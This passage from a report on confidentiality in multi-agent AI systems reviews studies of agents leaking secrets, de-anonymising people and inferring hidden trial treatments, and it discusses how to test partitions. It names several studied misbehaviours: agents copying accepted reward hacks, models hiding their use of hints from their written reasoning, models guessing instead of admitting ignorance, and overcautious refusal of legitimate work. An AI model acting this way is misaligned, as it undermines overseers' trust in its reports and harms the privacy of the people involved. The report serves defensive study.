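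The usual defences reduce leaks in final answers but do little to stop leaks in internal messages and memory. In a separate set of scenarios without attacks, a filter on final answers cut leaks in those answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. Privacy instructions cut leaks in final answers to 19% and internal leaks only to 29%. Filtering the messages and memory as well cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. That seems a worthwhile trade-off for most confidential work. Filters that look for fixed patterns, such as social security numbers, would do much worse, because 82% of the leaks were paraphrases. For example, a model might write that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of copying the diagnostic code.

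Ogundoyin and Ikram reused 485 of these scenarios to test larger teams. The share of scenarios with a leak stayed between 61% and 63%, but more agents learned the secret. It reached at least one of the added agents in 35% of scenarios in a seven-agent team with one coordinator, and in 50% in a seven-agent hierarchy with two layers of coordinators. These leaks happened without any attack, because agents passed on the details of the task when they handed it over.

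Their proposed defence follows contextual integrity more closely than a blanket filter does. Before a message goes out, software looks for protected facts, checks whether the recipient may have them, and alters only those they may not. In their test, this cut improper disclosure from 96.7% to 29.3%. Deleting every sensitive fact cut it to 28.3%, but let through only 20.5% of the disclosures that the rules allowed, compared with 94.1% for the selective filter.

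A leak rate of 29% is still far too high for an interim result. Nearly all the remaining leaks occurred because the software failed to recognise the protected fact in the text. Information-flow control doesn't have to recognise the fact, but it blocks far more harmless messages.

### Disclosure through conduct

An agent can reveal a secret without writing it down anywhere. If a personal assistant keeps choosing vegetarian restaurants for its user, and then orders vegetarian catering for her meeting, the caterer can guess her diet.

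Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, measured how much an outsider could learn about a user by sending the user's agent ordinary requests. The outsider saw only the agent's replies and visible actions, not its stored notes about the user. The researchers scored the outsider's guesses from 0 to 1, with wrong guesses and missed facts both lowering the score. Their method scored 0.62, while the best of seven earlier methods scored 0.10. On three commercial memory services, from Google, Amazon and Mem0, their method scored 0.50 with at most three requests. The researchers had first confirmed that each service had retained the facts, so an outsider who didn't know what was there would probably do worse.

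Checking each reply separately was a weak defence. With one such check, the method still recovered about 65% as much as with no defence, and with another about 90%, because replies that were harmless on their own revealed private information when combined. A third defence checked whether the agent would have made the same choice without the private information, and withheld choices that gave too much away. It lowered the average score to 0.19, but also made the agent worse at personalised tasks.

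That loss is hard to avoid, because the information is meant to change the agent's choices. The same test would suit an institution whose agent needs a secret for only part of its job. For example, if the statistics agent would have scheduled the same meetings without seeing the interim result, its calendar reveals nothing about that result.

An agent's behavior may reveal little about a secret that doesn't affect its task. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared 244 pairs of runs that differed only in one protected fact, using features such as how often the agent called a tool. A statistical model could tell the two runs apart at most 57% of the time, against 50% by chance, and the researchers traced this small advantage to the way they had generated the pairs.

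Web searches are much more revealing, because an agent chooses pages according to what it needs to know. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied what a website's operator could infer from the links an agent followed there. They tested four agents, including OpenAI's Codex, with three models on 500 Stack Exchange questions and 378 turns of conversation with fictional users.

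On the same 0-to-1 scale, the operator scored an average of 0.89 for recovering the subjects of the Stack Exchange questions and 0.80 for recovering facts about the fictional users. The first figure excludes the 6% of attempts in which the agent left no usable trail. When the researchers replaced the agent's choices with random ones in a test with Codex, the score fell to 0.10, so the information came from the choices. The operator needed a link to its site on a page that the agent was already visiting, and the researchers had planted such links on 2,600 pages. It is unclear how often a real attacker could arrange this.

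Four existing defences lowered the scores by at most 0.03. One of them was FIDES, whose designers had warned that it would not stop this kind of inference. The score for questions fell from 0.89 to 0.39 when Liang and colleagues made the agent download every page linked from a site and choose among the copies in private. The operator's guesses still included the true subjects, but they also included many false ones. The agent fetched more than four times as many pages, though its use of the model rose by only about 10% to 30%.

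Liang and colleagues tested only outside websites, but anyone who can read an institution's browsing logs is in a similar position. If the interim-statistics agent suddenly starts reading about drug-induced liver failure, the IT department may learn something the firewall was supposed to keep from it.

### When another agent breaks the rule

An agent that keeps a secret when tested alone may reveal it among other agents. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) describes a simulated social network of 2,533 agents, each holding a detailed private profile of a fictional human user. Nobody asked the agents to reveal anything, but in one thread, early replies mentioned the user's name, age, employer and health, and later ones added family details.

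OpenAI's models improperly disclosed private information in 45.3% of cases in this setting, compared with 20% in an earlier single-question test. Some of that increase may reflect more opportunities to disclose. In a further experiment with deliberate social pressure, the rate stayed above 37.8% even when the agents had explicit privacy instructions.

Agents were also more likely to disclose something after seeing another agent do so, by a factor of eight according to the paper's summary or 5.1 according to its introduction. They may have been imitating each other, but agents in the same thread also share a topic, and some topics lead to more disclosure than others. Disclosure rates differed about tenfold between communities.

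*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives firmer evidence of imitation, although for a different rule. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code could not pass. He told them not to write code that merely tricked the test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

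Vaid could establish the cause because in many of his experiments he planted the record himself and changed one detail at a time. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when he added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats but left them in the record, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated.

None of this work tested whether agents keep secrets. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The first is that agents may take an accepted cheat as permission. If so, an agent that sees a colleague's improper message go through might treat the confidentiality rule as relaxed. The second is that the cheat showed agents how to pass a test that honest code could not pass. This effect would probably not carry over to confidential information, because an agent doesn't need to be shown how to disclose a fact. The results from the social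 network suggest that disclosure can spread too, but they can't show how much of the spread is due to agents seeing it as permitted.

Even so, an institution has good reason to delete an improper message from shared records instead of marking it as a violation. Vaid did not test whether deletion stops cheating from spreading. But if the message contains a secret, every agent that reads it learns the secret, even if the message is marked and no agent imitates the violation.

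Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if it showed that the system had accepted it. An agent that notices a leak therefore needs a way to alert the others before the leak becomes an accepted part of the record.

The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions against ranking models on this basis, because another team found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. An institution would have to test whether its own agents, working together, follow its confidentiality rules.

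## Can AI models work out what they have not been shown?

The safety-review agent in the hypothetical drug trial never receives the treatment code, but it may be able to work out who is taking the drug from the side-effect reports it needs for its job. Most of the evidence on how well models make such deductions comes from experiments in which they try to identify the people in anonymous records.

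### Two famous cases, repeated by agents

In 2006 Netflix published film ratings from almost half a million subscribers, without their names. In 2008 Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that someone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings from another source could often pick out that subscriber's record. They had to design a formula for this that gave more weight to rare films and tolerated small errors.

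*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do the same without being given a formula. Each agent received the records of 1,000 subscribers and a few ratings by one of those subscribers. About half of those ratings were off by a star, and the dates were off by up to three weeks. The agent could write and run code, but it was told only to compare films, ratings and dates. The table shows how often each method found the right subscriber.

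| Films known | 2008 formula | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

With eight films, the old formula worked as well as the agents did, so the agents only saved the work of designing it. With two films, GPT-5 did much better than the formula because it used weak clues, such as how close the dates were. Claude 4.5 often couldn't decide between several candidates.

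The second case also began in 2006, when AOL released its users' search histories with numbers in place of names. Ko and colleagues chose 40 histories in which the same places, jobs or interests kept coming up, and gave them to a Google Gemini agent that could search the web. The agent named ten people whose public records fitted the searches. Nobody has a list of the true identities, so the researchers had to judge the matches themselves. A typical user would probably be harder to identify, because the chosen histories were rich in clues.

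### Identifying someone without being asked

In both tests, the researchers told the agent to identify people. Nobody running a blinded trial would ask an agent to break the blind, so it matters more whether agents identify people during ordinary work. Ko and colleagues built the InferLink benchmark to measure this.

Each test has two small tables of ten records, such as a list of customers and a set of anonymous product reviews. Exactly one person appears in both. The tables have five columns in common, two of which are distinctive enough to identify that person, such as an unusual number of refunds. Only the request changes between versions of a test. One version asks for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Another asks the agent to find anyone who appears in both tables, and another to find one particular customer among the anonymous records. Each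 model took 180 tests, first with ordinary instructions and then with an added instruction to protect privacy. The task score, from 0 to 1, measures whether the agent did the work.

| Request | Model | Person identified: ordinary / privacy instructions | Task score: ordinary / privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | o4-mini | 40% / 5% | 0.82 / 0.75 |
| Ordinary analysis | GPT-5 | 13% / 0% | 0.87 / 0.77 |
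| Ordinary analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% / 7% | 0.97 / 0.92 |
| Find anyone in both tables | o4-mini | 48% / 7% | 0.73 / 0.63 |
| Find anyone in both tables | GPT-5 | 85% / 0% | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Find anyone in both tables | Claude 4.5 | 92% / 7% | 0.98 / 0.82 |
| Find one particular person | o4-mini | 72% / 20% | 0.77 / 0.60 |
| Find one particular person | GPT-5 | 85% / 2% | 0.87 / 0.82 |
| Find one particular person | Claude 4.5 | 98% / 3% | 0.99 / 0.45 |

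Claude 4.5 identified the person in 77% of the ordinary analyses without being asked. GPT-5 did so in only 13%, but in 85% when asked, so its low figure reflects its default behavior more than its ability. The design made identification easy. Every task needed both tables, which gave the agent a reason to match their records. Real databases also contain many people with similar records, which makes identification harder.

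The privacy instruction worked well in the ordinary analyses and lowered scores only slightly. When the user was looking for one person, it cut Claude 4.5's score by more than half, because the agent also refused legitimate parts of the work.

The benchmark counts an identification only when the agent states it. An agent that has learned not to name anyone may still work out who a person is, and the benchmark would miss this. In a blinded trial, an unstated inference like this could be enough to bias the agent's judgement.

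### Finding people among thousands

In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from ordinary text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could also identify the people.

The researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names and links from the forum accounts, then tried to match each profile to the right account among about 89,000. One model summarised what each person had written, and software picked the 100 accounts most similar to the profile. A second model chose the best of these, and a third checked the choice and rated its confidence. When the researchers accepted only the most confident matches, so that 99% were correct, they found 45.1% of the people, compared with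 0.1% for a version of the Netflix formula and 4.4% for the similarity search alone.

These people had linked their two accounts publicly, so they were probably easier to match than someone trying to stay hidden. The method also worked better when it had more text. In a test that matched two sets of posts by the same Reddit users, based on the films they discussed, it found 3% of users who mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who mentioned ten or more in both, with 90% of matches correct. An agent that reads a patient's whole file is closer to the case with ten or more films.

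People also reveal who they are when they talk to AI systems. Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with names and publication titles removed. Lermen and colleagues ran an agent on 33 of the interviews and judged that it identified nine scientists correctly and two wrongly. It refused or gave no answer for the rest. Ko and colleagues confirmed six identities in the same collection. They also tested their agent on 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, and it identified one person. They could confirm this because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people they knew.

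### Do stronger models infer better?

The clearest recent comparison comes from anonymous peer review. Many scientific conferences require authors to review other submissions, so an anonymous reviewer's own paper is often among those submitted. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) tried to identify that paper from the review's subject matter and writing style. They took 298 reviews from a platform where reviewers sign their names, removed the signatures, and ranked the candidate papers for each review, typically 414. A statistical method shortlisted 20 papers, and a language model then reordered them.

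| Method | Reviewer's own paper ranked first | Cost of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.5% | – |
| Statistical method alone | 26.5% | – |
| With GPT-6 Luna | 34.6% | $2.74 |
| With Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.3% | $81 |
| With GPT-6 Astra | 56.4% | $143 |

All three models worked from the same shortlists, which contained the right paper 67.4% of the time. When the right paper was on the shortlist, Astra identified it about 84% of the time, compared with about half for the cheaper Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 declined 9% of the judgements on safety grounds and might otherwise have scored higher.

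Newer models also did much better than older ones. When models had to score every paper without a shortlist, Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, ranked the right paper first in 7% of cases, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 18.5%. Astra did so in 70% of a sample of 20 reviews.

Disguising the writing style helped only partly. After an AI system paraphrased the reviews into neutral academic English, Luna's success rate fell from 34.6% to 20.5%. The paraphrase removed most of the clues in the style but almost none of those in the content, such as which methods the reviewer knew well.

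Comparisons with people are less reliable. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) asked 20 graduate researchers to read a paper's title and abstract and pick its author from five experts in the same field. The researchers were right 11% of the time, and the open model Qwen2.5-72B was right 42% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time, so something had gone wrong with the human side of the test. The researchers ranked the true author last in 39% of cases, about twice as often as chance would, perhaps because familiar names misled them. It is fairer to say that the model did about twice as well as chance than four times as well as people.

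### Reasoning, background knowledge and price

A model might work out what it has not been shown because it reasons well, because it has more information or can look it up, or because it is cheap enough to run on every record. An institution can limit what an agent looks up but can't do much about how well it reasons, so it helps to know whether reasoning or information matters more. Comparing a small model with a large one doesn't settle this, because the large one usually has both better reasoning and more information.

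Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, came closer to separating the causes. They used 127 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had masked names, dates, places and other identifying details. They had a small model, Qwen3 4B, try to fill in each gap using a searchable collection of documents, and compared an ordinary version of the model with one trained to reason at length. They also varied the collection, which held either general material alone, such as legal reports and summaries, or that material plus the original rulings.

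| Documents the model could search | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| General material | 12.1% of gaps filled correctly | 14.5% |
| With the original rulings | 42.8% | 55.0% |

Reasoning added 2 points with general material and 12 with the originals, while access to the originals added 31 points without reasoning and 41 with it. Background knowledge therefore mattered far more than reasoning in this test, and reasoning helped more when the model had relevant information. A strong model might have gained more from reasoning than this small one did.

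Few people who want to unmask a document already have the original, so the first row is the more realistic case. The same caution applies to *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, which found that models could recover 80% of masked details in Wikipedia biographies when the originals were in the collection being searched. Without the originals, but with the rest of Wikipedia's biographies to search, the model recovered about 10%.

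Their test on artificial clinical notes is more worrying for hospitals. The model filled 18% of the gaps without any other documents, and 42% when it could search the other notes, some of which were about the same patient. An agent that can search the rest of a patient's file may therefore work out much of what a hospital has masked in one note.

More reasoning had mixed effects elsewhere. When Lermen and colleagues told the checking model to reason harder, they found 45% of people instead of 36% at the strictest standard, but no more at a looser one. When Gloire and Mitra had one model revise another's guesses about who wrote a paper, which added no clues beyond the title and abstract, accuracy fell to 35%.

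The biggest change for institutions may be the price of identifying people. Lermen and colleagues point out that their models used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. Most anonymous people used to be safe because an investigator's time was so expensive. The study's web-searching agent cost between $1 and $4 per person, and GPT-6 Luna made nearly 6,000 comparisons between reviews and papers for less than $3. A nurse might wonder about one patient's treatment, but an agent can try to work out the treatment of every patient in a trial in an afternoon.

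### Harmless answers from several agents

Limiting what each agent can look up helps less if an agent can question the others. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes a customer called John. One agent has his customer number, another has a record of that customer buying a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and a third has records showing that he has made no insurance claim for a heart condition. Someone who asks all three may conclude that John is secretly worried about his heart.

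The researchers built 119 scenarios of this kind, in which no single agent held enough information to reveal the secret. An attacking agent questioned the others one at a time. The questioned agents also had to handle harmless questions that took several of them to answer, so refusing everything would have earned a poor score.

| Defence | Result measured | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
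| Each agent considers only its own data | Secrets protected | 31.1% | 34.1% | 70.5% |
| | Harmless tasks completed | 68.9% | 65.9% | 63.6% |
| Each agent also considers what the questioner may be trying to learn | Secrets protected | 88.8% | 96.6% | 94.2% |
| | Harmless tasks completed | 57.1% | 52.9% | 61.6% |
| Agents share their histories and any one can block an answer | Secrets protected | 86.5% | 89.9% | 88.0% |
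| | Harmless tasks completed | 70.2% | 69.7% | 66.3% |

The attack was close to a worst case, because the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan of what to ask and whom. A real agent would have to think of the plan itself, or find the combination by chance during other work. With the simplest defence, GPT-5 protected secrets much better than the other two, so greater capability also helps defenders.

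The shared-history defence gives the best balance here, but in a blinded trial it could show agents information they should not have, because the agents pool the questions they have received and the answers they have given. For example, if the supply agent had told a pharmacist which packs hold the drug, the safety-review agent would read that answer in the shared history. An agent whose only duty is checking could read the histories instead.

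Information can build up even when nobody asks a suspicious question. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses a chain of agents, each of which has private data and passes only its output to the next. An output can depend on private data without containing them, and later agents work from that output. The paper therefore measures the leak for the whole chain, as how much someone could infer about every agent's private data from the final output.

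### Can a model tell which patients are on the drug?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a current AI agent can work out from a blinded trial's records who received which treatment. The closest studies tested older methods, people or whole trials.

For some drugs, there is no need to test whether an AI model can identify who took them. Side effects in the MDMA trial were so distinctive that simple multiplication, which any current model can do, identifies many of the patients who took the drug. It is uncertain whether models can do the same for drugs with subtler effects, but they might detect patterns in laboratory values or doctors' notes that people miss.

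Speech is one possible source of such patterns. *Quantitative natural language processing markers of psychoactive drug effects* (Ahuja, Zaher and Palaniyappan, 2025) reviewed 14 studies in which software analysed what people said or wrote after taking a drug. Researchers have distinguished MDMA from placebo by speech with 88% accuracy, and methamphetamine from placebo with 69%. The studies were small, with 4 to 71 participants each, and no two analysed language in the same way. They also used methods much older than current language models. The drugs they tested are ones people take for their effects on the mind, so a drug such as a blood-pressure tablet would probably be harder to detect from speech.

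People can also notice things that the records leave out. In a trial of treatments for depressed adolescents, the patients, their parents, the prescribing doctors and the independent evaluators all guessed treatments better than chance, according to *Treatment guesses in the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study*. Recorded side effects did not appear to explain the accuracy of these guesses. The trial had recorded side effects poorly, and people may have noticed slight mental or physical changes that nobody wrote down, which an agent with access only to the written records would have missed.

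Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, studied whole trials instead of patients. He took registered trial plans and removed every field that named or described the treatment. A language model could still identify the class of drug 45% of the time from what remained, such as the disease, the entry criteria and the outcome measure, compared with 2% by chance. The class of drug is not secret in a blinded trial, but the result shows that the rest of a document can reveal a lot about a deleted field.

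He also asked models to predict the difference between the arms. Without information about the treatment, Claude Sonnet 5 had 46% less squared error than a method that always predicted the average. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had 29% less, about the same as a statistical model trained on earlier trials. An agent that has read only the protocol may therefore be able to predict the trial's result fairly well. Some of this accuracy may come from memorized results, because many were public before the newer models were trained.

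### From poor guesses to an interim result

An agent can be bad at guessing individual treatments and still learn roughly which arm is ahead. Suppose a trial has two equal arms, and an agent that can read both side effects and outcomes sorts the patients into "probably drug" and "probably placebo". It gets a share *a* of each arm right. If its mistakes have nothing to do with how well patients did, then on average:

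difference between its two groups = (2*a* − 1) × true difference between the arms

If the agent sorts patients with the 69% accuracy reported for methamphetamine (*a* = 0.69), the difference between its groups is 38% of the difference between the real arms. The agent can see which group is doing better without knowing how accurate its sorting was. If it knows the accuracy, it can divide by 0.38 to estimate the true difference. Dividing also multiplies the random error by about 2.6, so the agent needs about seven times as many patients as someone with the treatment code for the same precision. In a trial of 7,000 patients, its estimate would be about as precise as an unblinded comparison of 1,000. With the 88% accuracy reported for MDMA, it would need only 1.7 times as many patients as someone with the code.

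Statisticians already have methods that could be a starting point for working out which patients received the drug and which the control. *Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies* (2025) describes one that looks for safety problems by comparing side effects in a running trial with those in earlier trials. While the trial is blinded, the method treats the trial's patients as an unlabelled mixture of drug and control. It does not sort individual patients into the two groups, but it already combines most of the data needed to do so.

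### False matches and confident guesses

A method that looks accurate in a test may produce mostly false matches in real use, because tests usually guarantee that a match exists. Suppose a method finds 45% of the people who are in a database and wrongly names someone for 1% of those who aren't. If only 100 of 10,000 people are in the database, it will make 45 correct matches and 99 false ones.

Lermen and colleagues report that their method could avoid this problem by reporting a match only when it was very confident. They calculate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the method would still find about 9% of the matches, and nine in ten of those it reported would be correct. To achieve this, it could make only about one false match per million people without a match. The test included 5,000 such people, far too few to establish such a low rate.

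The answers may also have been in some models' training data. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on Hacker News and Reddit, though they argue that memory alone can't explain why extra reasoning helped. The signed reviews in the peer-review test had also been public. Trials that use models in their analysis face the same problem. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) warns that a model asked to predict patients' outcomes might have been trained on the real ones, which would undermine the statistical guarantee behind the method. Its checks found no sign of this. An institution's unpublished records are safer in this respect, unless the institution has trained a model on them.

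Models also differ in how often they guess instead of answering "I don't know". Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in October and November 2026 that leading models guessed on 4% to 59% of the factual questions they could not answer correctly. Those questions did not involve patient records, but the habit would be harmful there. A model that guesses may name a treatment for every patient, including the many whose records contain no clue about which one they received.

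A wrong inference can do as much damage as a right one. John may have bought the blood pressure monitor for his mother, but an insurer that acted on the guess would treat him as if he had a weak heart. In the drug trial, a safety-review agent that wrongly decides a patient is on placebo may dismiss early liver damage as a coincidence. If the agent writes its guess into shared notes, other agents may treat it as fact.

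Beliefs about treatment can distort a trial whether or not they are true. *Placebo and Side Effects Confound Clinical Trials on New Antitussives* gives the example of a cough medicine trial with 100 patients in each arm. If half the patients in each arm believe they are on the medicine, their expectations help both arms equally and the comparison stays fair. Problems arise when the belief is more common in one arm, or when patients form the belief because of their outcome.

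Some guesses in the vitamin C and MDMA trials may have been based on the outcome in this way. *Comparative efficacy of placebos in short-term antidepressant trials for major depression* describes an antidepressant trial in which the drugs looked more effective among patients whose clinicians had guessed they were on active treatment. Those patients also had more pronounced side effects, so either the side effects or the improvement may have prompted the guesses.

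An agent that reasoned this way could see a benefit that doesn't exist. Suppose a drug does nothing and half the patients in each arm get better anyway. The agent takes improvement as a hint that a patient got the drug, so it labels 60% of those who improved and 40% of those who didn't as "probably drug". When it compares its two groups, 60% of the "probably drug" patients improved, compared with 40% of the others.

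## How can an institution check that a partition has held?

A safety-review agent may work out who is taking the drug and never mention it, so an institution can't rely on the agent's reports to show whether the partition has failed. Trial statisticians have the same problem with people, so they ask participants to guess the hidden treatment and search the trial's records for patterns that a leak would leave. An institution can do both with agents. Unlike a person, an agent can also be rerun with the hidden information changed.

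### Scoring people's guesses

Researchers usually ask participants, and sometimes doctors or assessors, which treatment they think each participant received. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare the ways of scoring the answers. Bang's own index, from 2004, scores each arm separately. If everyone has to guess, the formula is:

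Bang's index = 2 × (right guesses ÷ all guesses) − 1

If people may also answer "don't know", it becomes:

Bang's index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ everyone asked

A score of 1 means everyone guessed right, 0 means the guesses were no better than chance, and −1 means everyone guessed wrong. In the MDMA trial, for example, participants scored 0.88 in the drug arm and 0.50 in the placebo arm.

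James's index, from 1996, gives the whole trial a single score. With two arms, the formula simplifies to:

James's index = D + (1 − D) × W ÷ (2 × E)

D is the share of people who answer "don't know", W is the share of guesses that are wrong, and E is the share that would be wrong if the guesses were unrelated to the treatment. A score of 1 means complete blinding, 0.5 means random guessing, and 0 means no blinding.

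The first two rows below are real trials, and the third is an invented extreme.

| What people guessed | Right | Wrong | Don't know | Bang's index, by arm | James's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI or a person first assessed a heart scan | 1,130 | 845 | 1,520 | 0.07 and 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Whether acupuncture was real or sham | 44 | 19 | 0 | 1.00 and −0.81 | 0.44 |
| Drug or placebo, with everyone wrong | 0 | 200 | 0 | −1.00 and −1.00 | 1.00 |

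The heart-scan trial meets the usual cutoffs for successful blinding, below 0.2 or 0.3 on Bang's index and above 0.5 on James's. Yet 57% of the cardiologists' nearly 2,000 guesses were right, which would almost never happen by chance, so they had picked up some clue. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call the cutoffs ad hoc and put more trust in the estimate and its margin of error. An institution with a secret to protect should do the same, because a faint clue that recurs in every record reveals more as the records accumulate.

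In the acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture thought it was real, and 19 of the 21 who had the sham treatment thought theirs was real too. The guesses therefore hardly depended on the treatment, although the treated arm's guesses alone would suggest that blinding had failed completely. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* counts similar trials as well blinded. Its index subtracts the share of the control arm who guess "real" from the share of the treated arm who do, which gives 0.10 here.

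The invented row shows a flaw in James's index, which gives a perfect score when everyone is wrong. Someone who is always wrong has as much information as someone who is always right, because an observer can reverse their answers to get the correct ones.

The two indices also treat "don't know" differently. James's index counts it fully towards blinding. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* reports that Bang and colleagues objected to this because people may give that answer out of caution. In one trial of a cholesterol-lowering statin, researchers asked participants who had answered "don't know" to guess anyway. Of the 246 who did, 124 were right, almost exactly half, so those participants really didn't know, though others who give the same answer might.

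### What a right guess proves

The 2001 CONSORT guide included an item on how authors had evaluated the success of blinding. The 2010 version dropped this item. Its writers saw little evidence for the practice and doubted that the tests were valid. Hróbjartsson and colleagues' 2025 checklist for protocols has no item on guess tests either.

The main objection is that a right guess may show only that the treatment works. Suppose a placebo perfectly matches a drug, and 60% of patients improve on the drug and 30% on the placebo. Everyone who improves guesses "drug" and everyone else guesses "placebo". Then 60% of the drug arm and 70% of the placebo arm guess right, which gives Bang scores of 0.2 and 0.4. The trial looks partly unblinded even though nothing has leaked. David Sackett, a clinical epidemiologist, argued in 2007 that end-of-trial guesses can't be separated from hunches about whether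 the treatment works.

One response is to ask for guesses earlier, before patients have had time to improve. In *Drug-Free Noninvasive Thermal Nerve Block*, a test of sham devices, researchers asked for a guess at the end of every treatment session. Early guesses can't reflect clues that appear later, such as slow side effects, so researchers may need to ask more than once.

A guess based on improvement may also bias the trial's result. A patient who feels better in week two and concludes that she has the drug may report milder symptoms in week eight than she otherwise would. Guesses collected at the end of a trial are a poor test of blinding, as CONSORT argued, but that is a reason to collect them at better times rather than to stop collecting them. No index can turn the guesses into an estimate of how far off the trial's result is.

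### Traces in the enrolment records

Guess tests depend on people's answers, but recruiters who have been selecting patients may not admit what they knew. Their choices can still leave traces, such as numbered envelopes out of sequence or an age gap like the one in the hernia trial.

In 1999 Vance Berger and Derek Exner published a test for whether recruiters were predicting the next assignment from earlier ones and choosing patients accordingly. For each patient, a statistician calculates how likely treatment A was, given the block size and the assignments so far. In a block of four that runs AABB, the probability is 1/2 for the first patient, 1/3 for the second and zero for the other two. The statistician then compares outcomes among patients who got the same treatment. If nobody was predicting assignments, those who joined when A was likely should do about as well as those who joined when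 it was unlikely. If recruiters saved healthier patients for A, the patients who joined when A was likely will do better, even among those who received B.

This test misses a recruiter who has read the list, because she selects patients using their true assignment rather than its probability. Comparing the arms at the start of the trial might reveal this, but only if she selected on a characteristic the trial recorded. An institution could run both checks on a recruitment agent, using a log of which patients the agent put forward and when.

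### Asking an agent to guess

To give an agent a guess test, someone entitled to the treatment code, such as the monitoring committee's statistician, picks 50 patients on the drug and 50 on placebo. For each patient, a fresh copy of the safety-review agent reads everything it would normally see about that patient and has to answer "drug" or "placebo".

If the agent is right in 62 of 100 cases, its index is 2 × 0.62 − 1, or 0.24. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 2 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100), or 0.19, so the true index probably lies between 0.05 and 0.43. The agent can do better than chance, but 100 cases are too few to tell whether it has a faint clue or a strong one.

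Small leaks take many more cases to detect. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of distinguishing an agent's true accuracy from 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

| True accuracy | Bang's index | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | about 190 |
| 55% | 0.10 | about 780 |
| 52% | 0.04 | about 4,900 |
| 51% | 0.02 | about 19,600 |

An agent can get through thousands of cases, but many trials have fewer patients than that. Asking the agent about the same patient ten times doesn't make up for the small number of patients, because the repeats mostly measure how consistent the model is.

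The balance between drug and placebo matters too. If two thirds of the cases were on the drug, an agent that always answered "drug" would score 67% without knowing anything. The agent also shouldn't be allowed to answer "don't know". Suppose it declines half the cases and gets 31 of the other 50 right. Its index falls to 0.12, although it may know just as much as before. The statistician should report only the overall score, because a list of which guesses were right would reveal which cases were on the drug.

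Asking for treatment guesses early is easier with agents than with patients. The tester can give the files without any outcomes to one set of copies of the agent, and the complete files to another. If only the second set guesses better than chance, the agent is guessing from how well patients did. The tester can then delete the copies, so the working agent isn't left thinking about treatments, as a nurse might be after being asked.

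### Why the answer may understate the leak

An agent may refuse the question or answer at random because it has been trained not to name people or reveal medical details. It may also recognise the question as a test. Even a cooperative model can be influenced by something it doesn't report. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

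The guess test also differs from the agent's job. In the test, the model reads a patient's file and names the treatment in one word. When it writes a safety assessment, the same clues in the file might make it slightly more likely to blame the drug, without it ever deciding which arm the patient is in. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can tell the arms apart, but a score near zero doesn't show that its work is unaffected.

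### Changing only the secret

A tester can check the agent's work by running the agent twice on the same task, changing only the hidden value. If the partition holds, the change should not affect the work.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, two computer scientists, gave this idea a precise form in 1982. In their definition, one group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. For an agent, let *x* be everything it is allowed to read and *h* the hidden value. Noninterference then requires, for every *x* and any two hidden values *h*₁ and *h*₂:

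output(*x*, *h*₁) = output(*x*, *h*₂)

Language models don't fit this definition directly, because their software usually picks each word partly at random. The same agent may write two different reports from identical files. The requirement therefore has to apply to probabilities:

probability of each output given *x* and *h*₁ = probability of that output given *x* and *h*₂

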